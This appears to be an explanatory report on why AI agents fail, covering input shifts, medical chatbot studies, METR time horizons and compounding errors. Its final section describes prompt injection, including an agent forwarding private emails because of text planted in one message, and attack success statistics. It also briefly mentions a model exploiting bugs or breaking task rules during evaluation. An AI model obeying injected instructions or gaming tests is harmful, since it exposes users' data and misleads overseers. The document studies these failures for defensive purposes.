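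Altered inputs could account for a larger share of failures in a job that agents already do well. GAIA includes hard research tasks that require many steps, and the agent fails often enough that many of its failures could be ordinary mistakes. In a job where it solved 99.9 percent of requests in their usual wording, paraphrases that lowered its success rate by even 1 percentage point would cause most of the failures.

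### Why reliability rose so little

Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Their overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They calculate predictability from the agents' confidence ratings:

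predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

Here confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The researchers designed these measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved only 17 percent of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than most other agents'. Robustness to faults and format changes also had little room to rise, because some weak agents already scored near 1. The number of failures can therefore fall sharply while the overall score stays nearly flat.

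*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, and its scores rose much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, succeeded on all 16 runs 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models in the Princeton study were from May 2026, so its finding may not hold for later ones.

Corrections to the Princeton study also affect how much weight its earlier results deserve. The first version gave any task with mixed results a consistency score of zero, even if four of five runs agreed. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file or on public websites. The researchers fixed both problems in the final version, and Princeton reports that accuracy still rose faster than reliability.

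In a blog post about the earlier version, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may not be improving slowly in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) will be as hard to reach as the last.

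### Does enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report complete confidence. Some people might therefore object that developers could keep improving accuracy instead of measuring reliability separately.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect the gap to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a company can identify and send to people, while the other may fail on different tasks each time, so there is no safe set to give it. An agent can also do well on a benchmark but much worse when the wording changes slightly.

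The point about harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply. Automating a company's refunds doesn't become harder when researchers publish a new test. Agents could become accurate enough for many fixed jobs like this one long before they master the latest benchmark.

For consistency, the objection becomes strong well before accuracy is perfect, because an agent that seldom fails can't vary much in whether it succeeds. If an agent's accuracy A is at least 50 percent, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². That minimum is only 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, but it is 0.96 at 99 percent and 0.996 at 99.9 percent.

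No such minimum exists for robustness. An agent could solve 99.9 percent of requests in the wording its developers tested and fail most requests worded differently. Higher accuracy may improve robustness, as it did for many image classifiers, but doesn't guarantee it. So even a very accurate agent would need separate tests on altered tasks, although current agents fail mostly on unaltered ones.

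## What happens when users, languages, places or dates change?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers deliberately altered the inputs. In ordinary use, inputs change on their own as new customers arrive, a product launches in another country, or laws change. People also describe their problems less neatly than written test cases do.

### Prompts from new users, places and months

Seegmiller and Preum built a method called LENS to measure such changes. They used WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept the English requests and divided them in three ways:

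- by time, into 12 consecutive periods of equal size
- by user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day
- by location, into nine cities, states and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California

The researchers paired training prompts from one period, group or place with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings. In each setting, they compared two copies of the same model. One had learned from the training prompts and OpenAI's responses to them, and the other, called the oracle, had learned from prompts that matched the test. Both answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better response or declared a tie. The researchers trained three base models on each of 27 sets of training prompts, producing the study's 81 models.

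The headline "73% average loss" means that the model trained on old prompts lost 73 percent of these head-to-head comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73 percent. A model could answer every question correctly and still lose every comparison if its responses were always slightly worse. Two equally good models would also lose comparisons to each other. If they tied 16 percent of the time, each would lose 42 percent.

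| What changed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The passage of time made little difference, but changing the user group or location almost always produced the worse response.

MAUVE measures how similar two sets of text are. The language model first converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. An algorithm groups these points into clusters and finds what share of the old prompts, P, and the new prompts, Q, fall into each cluster. It then blends the two sets of shares in varying proportions:

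R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

For each blend, it measures how far P and Q each diverge from R. It converts each divergence d into a closeness score, exp(−cd), where c is a constant, and plots one score against the other. As λ varies, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical sets score 1, and sets that share no clusters score close to 0. Random samples of WildChat prompts averaged 0.96.

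MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of text are, does not reliably predict how much a shift hurts performance. User groups scored as more similar than time periods, yet changing the group led to twice as many losses. The study's design may explain part of this, because in the time comparisons the oracle also learned from earlier months and so shared much of its data with the other model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, barely distinguished most shifted prompts from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that they found little of it hard to predict.

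The location result may mainly reflect factors other than geography. Five of the nine places are American states, so an average similarity of 0.05 is surprisingly low. The example prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, and one from Massachusetts is a request for a story set in the zombie series *Z Nation*. A few prolific users with unusual hobbies could make two states look very different. The English filter also missed some French, and Seegmiller and Preum suggest that English dialects contribute, although they didn't test this.

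These results matter most to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its existing customers' prompts and then enters a new market. The models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the others. Frontier models learn from far more varied prompts, so they may lose much less performance. Even for small models, the remedy takes fairly little data, because the oracles needed only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from the new group or place.

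### Languages with little training text

A change of language can cause larger and better-documented losses. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reviews results on tasks built from FLORES-200, a set of texts translated into about 200 languages. The content is the same in each language, so the differences in scores can't be due to harder questions. Every model had its lowest average scores on African languages, which the report attributes partly to a shortage of training text.

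*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translates passages through a sequence of languages and back, then scores the result against the original. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on languages with plenty of available text, 91.6 on those with a moderate amount, and 79.4 on those with little (low-resource languages). The next-best model on low-resource languages, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4 on them. Errors accumulate along the sequence, so a single translation would probably lose less.

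Some low scores have little to do with language. Only Gemini 2.5 averaged above 45 percent on *IndicParam* (2025), which has more than 13,000 questions in 11 low-resource Indian languages. But the questions come from graduate-level exams in linguistics and literature, which would be hard in any language.

The gap in translation quality between low-resource and high-resource languages is narrowing. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, average translation scores across successive models rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages. The average shortfall from a perfect score fell by 27 percent for low-resource languages and 17 percent for high-resource ones. The argument that robustness will become the binding constraint requires the opposite, that errors shrink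 proportionally more slowly on rare inputs than on common ones. Translation scores aren't error rates, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against assuming that performance on low-resource languages will always be slow to improve.

These failures count as distribution shift only if the developer didn't test in the language. If a company tests its assistant in Hausa before offering it to Hausa speakers, the same errors show up as low average accuracy, but either way the assistant needs to get better at Hausa.

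Native speakers quickly notice clumsy grammar. A mistranslation is harder to catch, because someone who needs a translation usually can't read one of the two languages.

### Facts that change after training

The time comparison in LENS measures changes in what people ask, not concept shift, in which the right answers change. A model's training gives it no information about a law that passed after its training data ended, however accurate the model was on older questions.

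Developers can retrain the model or let it search for current information. Search succeeds only if the model runs a search, finds a current source and uses that source over what it learned in training. If these steps succeeded 90, 95 and 95 percent of the time (invented figures), the model would answer about 81 percent of questions about changed facts correctly.

If 5 percent of requests depend on such facts, a model without search would get up to five requests in 100 wrong for this reason. Search would reduce that to about 0.9 in 100. The model could then be used for a job that tolerates one error in 100, if it made almost no other mistakes, but not for a job that tolerates one in 1,000.

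The harm an error causes depends on how easily the user notices it. If a model writes code that calls a function removed from the latest version of a library, the program usually crashes and the programmer fixes it. But if the model quotes last year's tax threshold, the user may not learn of the mistake until the tax office finds it.

### Real people instead of written cases

Medical advice offers the clearest comparison between written test cases and real users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess everyday medical scenarios as if they were the patient. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

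The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
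| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition (the control group's odds were 1.76 times higher) and no better at choosing a course of action.

The first drop in the table, about 26 points, is the closest to distribution shift, because the model received a participant's messages instead of a complete case. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 opened with only partial information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Wording or chance could explain the difference.

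The second drop, at least 34 points, came after the model had often mentioned a relevant condition, so making the model more robust to incomplete messages would not fix it. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 39 percent were correct, so they were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a correct answer.

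When the models had the full scenario and worked without users, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3 percent of cases, compared with at most 44.2 percent for people using them. Removing every loss caused by the interaction would still leave the advice wrong more than 40 percent of the time, so the average accuracy of these models was low enough on its own to prevent safe use.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a scenario did not predict people's success on it. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks with simulated customers, such as *τ-bench*.

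### Do newer medical systems do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and later studies test parts of the same process with other systems. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, had 13,917 Fitbit users describe real symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot. Four versions interviewed the user or required a longer conversation, and the fifth was an ordinary chat led by the user. The first four were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the fifth, counting an answer as accurate if its list of five diagnoses included the user's.

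The versions differed in their instructions to the model, so the same model could recover information by asking better questions. Accuracy fell only modestly in another population, from 77.7 percent for the Fitbit users to 72.6 percent for a panel of 1,509 people from the general public, even though the panel reported a very different mix of illnesses. However, only 1,228 of the Fitbit users reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and some of those reports may be wrong.

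Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the British study largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. But judging by that study's figures, more than half the loss seems to have come later, when users chose among the model's suggestions. The Fitbit study scored the model's list rather than what users decided to do, so it can't show whether better interviews lead to better decisions.

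In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with patients at a primary care clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But patients then discussed the results with their own clinician, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how patients would manage alone.

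Advice about where to seek care has improved less. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 written cases. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time, and newer models were no better overall. The cases were complete, so users' poor descriptions can't explain the errors.

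*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended that some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, be seen within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care. The 960 responses came from 60 cases with 16 variations each, so a few difficult cases could account for many of the failures.

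The format of that test may have made the results look worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages written the way patients write. Average accuracy across five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, was 63.6 percent on the exam-style questions and 70.1 percent on the patient-style messages, so natural wording doesn't always lower accuracy.

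*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports the opposite effect after a language model retold 1,000 medical exam questions in patients' voices. Retellings that emphasized financial strain or family and tradition were more than twice as long as those in a clinical voice. Most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, so the content had changed as well as the voice.

### Will anyone notice the mistake?

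A doctor who checks a model's advice can catch errors that a patient would miss, but can also trust the model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on wrong advice.

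A trial in Kenya found neither harm nor a clear benefit from giving clinicians a language model's help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients at 16 facilities. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0 percent of the others, not a significant difference. Clinicians made the decisions in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that advise patients directly.

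### Which changes matter most?

The table applies the four-part yardstick to these shifts. The entries on cost and detection are rough judgments.

| Change | How often it occurs | Loss when it occurs | Cost of an error | How easily people notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later prompts, small specialized model | Continually | Slight | Usually low | Fairly easily |
| New user group or place, small specialized model | When a product reaches new users | Usually a worse response, by an unknown amount | Depends on the product | Fairly easily |
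| Low-resource language | Never for some products, always for others | About 14 points for the best model in round-trip translation | Depends on the task | Hard if the reader knows only one language |
| Outdated fact | Often in law, pricing and software | Most affected answers without search | High in law and finance | Hard, unless software crashes |
| Patient instead of a written case | Up to about 4% of chatbot queries | About 26 points before the patient decides | Very high in emergencies | Hard for patients |

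The 4 percent figure combines two estimates that Breda and colleagues cite: up to one in five chatbot queries concerns medical knowledge, and nearly a fifth of health conversations involve symptoms or a condition.

Outdated facts and patients' incomplete accounts deserve the most attention because the errors they cause can be harmful and hard to notice. Companies can reduce these errors without making the underlying model more robust, by supplying current documents and asking patients better questions. Neither remedy would have been enough for the chatbots in the British study, which gave poor advice about where to seek care even when they had all the facts.

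## What happens when agents work longer or their tools change?

An agent can cause distribution shift itself, because its actions affect what it sees next. If it edits the wrong file early in a job, it spends the rest of the job in a project unlike any its developers tested.

Long jobs are harder for an agent partly because ordinary errors add up over many steps, which can happen without any distribution shift. An early error can also cause distribution shift by leading the agent into situations it never met in training.

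### How errors grow with the length of a job

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the job. It finishes 99 percent of 10-step jobs, 90 percent of 100-step jobs and 37 percent of 1,000-step jobs. This compounding error happens even if every step resembles the agent's training data.

The theory of self-induced shift comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings mostly show situations that the expert reached. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly such a program could do elsewhere. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach, the job has T steps, and each bad step costs 1. After its first error, the program may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining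 step is bad. An error at step t then costs up to T − t + 1, so the expected extra cost is at most:

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell state the bound in a slightly looser form:

program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

If ε is 0.01 percent, the first formula allows about half a bad step in a 100-step job but about 50 in a 1,000-step job. A job ten times as long can therefore have 100 times as many bad steps.

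Learning to recover from errors lowers the bound. If each error leads to at most u bad steps before the program is back on course, errors add at most about uTε bad steps, which grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5, the bound for the 1,000-step job falls from 50 bad steps to half a step. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published DAgger, a training method meant to teach this kind of recovery. The program acts, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the program also trains on those labels. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, can have a similar benefit because the model encounters the results of its own mistakes. The squared growth is therefore a worst case and does not predict how today's agents will perform.

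The bound also applies to the number of bad steps rather than the number of failed jobs. If the first error ruins a job, later errors don't change the outcome. Self-induced shift causes extra failures only when the agent could otherwise have repaired the error. An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps finishes 37 percent of 100-step jobs if it never repairs an error, and 90 percent if it repairs nine errors in ten.

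### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how agents handle longer tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and the people who set the times knew no more about each project than a new hire would.

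In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours.

METR added longer tasks in November 2026. In the title of their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so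 the one-week figure is partly a guess.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks also matters, since excluding the publicly available ones cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the task's rules.

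### From 50 percent to 99 percent

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a horizon for a much higher success rate than 50 percent. METR's statistical model provides one. If h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the probability of completing a task of length t is:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Rearranging gives (t/h)^b = 1/p − 1, so the horizon at success rate p is:

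t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 16 × 1/4, or 4 hours. Its 99% horizon is 16/99 hours, or about 10 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling a task's length then squares the probability of success, and the horizon is:

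t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For the same agent, this gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Ord thought the model's good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a Weibull model, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

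p = 0.5^[(t/h)^k]

If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant, as Ord had assumed. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model and about 0.37 for humans, which persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

The table applies all three models to the agent with a 16-hour horizon. The values of b and k are illustrative, not fitted to the same data.

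| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic model, b = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 33% |
| Constant risk | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 35% |

If the risk of failure falls during a task, the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones than it would with a constant risk. Hamilton suggests that agents which get through the early part of a task have overcome its main problems. Another explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Ord had already pointed out in his first paper that averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the risk appear to fall, even if it is constant within each task. A k below 1 therefore doesn't prove that agents become more dependable as they work.

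### Why the 99% horizon is mostly guesswork

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its existing set has about 230 tasks, grouped into 80 families of similar tasks.

The available data also can't settle whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the two fit about equally well, and estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ 20-fold, and calls those horizons "deeply uncertain".

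Even the 10-minute figure assumes that b = 1. Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a b of about 0.6, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. But that low b partly reflects occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

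Task length is also a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI when the task takes a human between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changed across that range. The 10- and 14-minute estimates both fall within it, so a tiny change in the measured success rate could move either estimate by many minutes.

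### Where errors enter and whether agents recover

Time horizons show how often agents fail, but not how they fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18 percent of the run, but they usually became visible much later.

An agent can create its own unfamiliar situation. In one reported example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. A few odd actions by the agent, rather than any outside change, had put it in a situation where waiting, which is normally sensible, could never work.

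The table shows how the 95 failures began.

| Origin of the error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Made-up fact, result or input | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| Poor coordination between agents | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or interface | 7% |
| Defective instructions | 4% |
| Fault in the outside environment | 1% |

Most of these failures began with an ordinary mistake. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again.

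These figures don't show how often agents recover in general, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes runs that succeeded because the agents fixed every mistake. Some of the failed runs also contained mistakes that the agents had repaired before a different one caused the failure. Claude, a language model, did the labeling. In 59 percent of the runs where people had also marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice of where the error began was within one step of theirs.

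Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, included successes as well. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two agent designs. With the simpler design, average success was 76 percent on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes and 52 percent on tasks that take them at least 2 hours.

They conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, and suggest that a confused agent tends to stay confused. The faster decline appears in some weaker models but not in the best ones. They assume that a long task (30 minutes to 2 hours) has about four times as many steps as a short one. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76 percent of short tasks, so independent errors would predict 33 percent on long ones, but it managed only 22 percent. The same calculation predicts 74 percent for DeepSeek V3, which managed 85 percent.

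Many failures on the longest tasks also came too early to result from accumulated errors. On tasks of at least 2 hours, 11 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs ended without completing even the first and simplest part. These runs made up more than half of its failures. Khanal and colleagues interpret such early failures as further evidence that errors lead to more errors. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are often harder from the start.

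The kind of work mattered more than its length. On software tasks, agents completed an average of 90 percent of the work on the shortest tasks and 44 percent on the longest. On document tasks, the average barely changed, from 74 to 71 percent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This is consistent with errors growing with the number of steps, although software tasks may also be harder.

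Some runs did look like self-induced shift. Khanal and colleagues detected "meltdowns", in which an agent loops or contradicts what it saw earlier, by looking for sudden disorder in its choice of tools. The meltdown rate reached 19 percent and was highest among the strongest models, which tried more ambitious plans. Giving agents a notebook for recording observations didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks, and made some perform worse. If a note contains an error, the agent rereads the error at every step.

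### When tools and services change

Tools can also change after developers build an agent. A website might move a button, a software library might rename a function, or a supplier might withdraw a service. These changes are distribution shift in the usual sense, and they have more chances to affect a long job.

Suppose an agent performs a 50-step job and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, so it completes 95 percent of jobs. A supplier then redesigns one page, and the agent handles the new version correctly only 80 percent of the time. If the job uses that page once, the agent completes 76 percent of jobs. If the job uses it ten times and the agent has to work out the new version each time, it completes only 10 percent. If the agent works it out once and remembers it, the rate stays near 76 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a robustness score for a single action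 is a poor predictor of success on a long job.

As with outdated facts, changes that cause no error message are the hardest to handle. If a field that used to hold a price in dollars now holds cents, every call still succeeds, but the agent uses the wrong price for the rest of the job.

The mild format changes in the Princeton study reduced agents' accuracy by only about 5 percent on average, but two of the studies of long tasks ran into more serious changes by accident. Khanal and colleagues had planned to test two Llama 4 models through a single supplier, but its service returned a "no endpoints found" error throughout the main run, so they replaced both models. Three free models hit their daily usage limits after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent.

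Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined 58 recorded runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the model supplier's content filter blocked a request and crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. People who labeled the runs blamed another agent in 21 cases, usually the one browsing the web. A more accurate model would not have stopped the software from printing an answer after a crash.

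These accidents show that services can fail in ways developers didn't plan for, but not how often this happens in use. The table of error origins lists low shares for tools and environments, but we can't infer the frequency from those either, because the runs involved questions and programming exercises, mostly in isolated test environments. In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

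### How much of the failure is shift?

Repeated runs give the best estimate of how often an agent's results on a task are consistent and how often they vary. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Compounding independent errors can't explain this pattern by themselves. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance on every task, all six runs would agree on only about 3 percent of tasks, but they agreed on two-thirds. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, then about two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. The other third came from tasks it solved in some runs but not others, as we would expect from compounding errors.

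Lack of ability most likely explains most of the failures on tasks that GPT-5 never solved. Self-induced shift could still explain some of them, if the model made the same early mistake on every run and could not recover from it. To distinguish the two, researchers could restart the agent halfway through a failed run, once with its mistake in place and once with the mistake corrected. If the agent finished only the corrected version, it could do the remaining work but could not recover from its mistake.

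On this evidence, more than half of failures on tasks near an agent's horizon probably happen because the agent lacks the ability, and most of the rest come from ordinary errors that add up because agents seldom fix them. Self-induced shift makes some of those errors harder to fix, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main cause. Tool changes cause few failures in these tests, largely because the tests keep the tools fixed. This split is a rough estimate based on one model from 2025 and mostly on software tasks. It would also change for tasks much shorter than the horizon, where agents seldom lack the ability and a single changed tool could cause most of the failures.

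Moving from these tests to actual work is another kind of shift. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR-style horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The horizon for 80 percent success on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of AI capability instead of METR's own tests, and notes the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a company that planned around a benchmark horizon of several hours could be badly disappointed.

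METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Companies can supply some of that context, just as they can supply current documents to prevent outdated answers. Other gaps look more like missing ability. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeed on 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard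 the group expects of its employees.

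## Do security and safety training hold on unfamiliar inputs?

New customers and redesigned websites can make an agent fail by accident. An attacker looks for inputs that will make it fail, and average test performance is a poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

Prompt injection is the main example. Someone puts instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent will read during a task, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an agent that forwards private emails to a stranger while summarizing an inbox, because of text in one message. The attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

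### Why a 1 percent success rate is high

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an agent resists 99 percent of attacks, it has only a 37 percent chance of resisting 100 independent attempts, and the company deploying it needs all of them to fail. The attacker's pass@100, the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds, is therefore 63 percent.

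Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, success would have been almost certain within 30, so some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

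### Success rates in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to test agents against prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it, which makes such errors very hard to notice.

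More capable models were not reliably more secure. Miller and colleagues explain why accuracy on familiar and shifted images rises together, but their explanation assumes that nobody picks the shift to exploit a model's weaknesses, so it doesn't cover this case.

The competition gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

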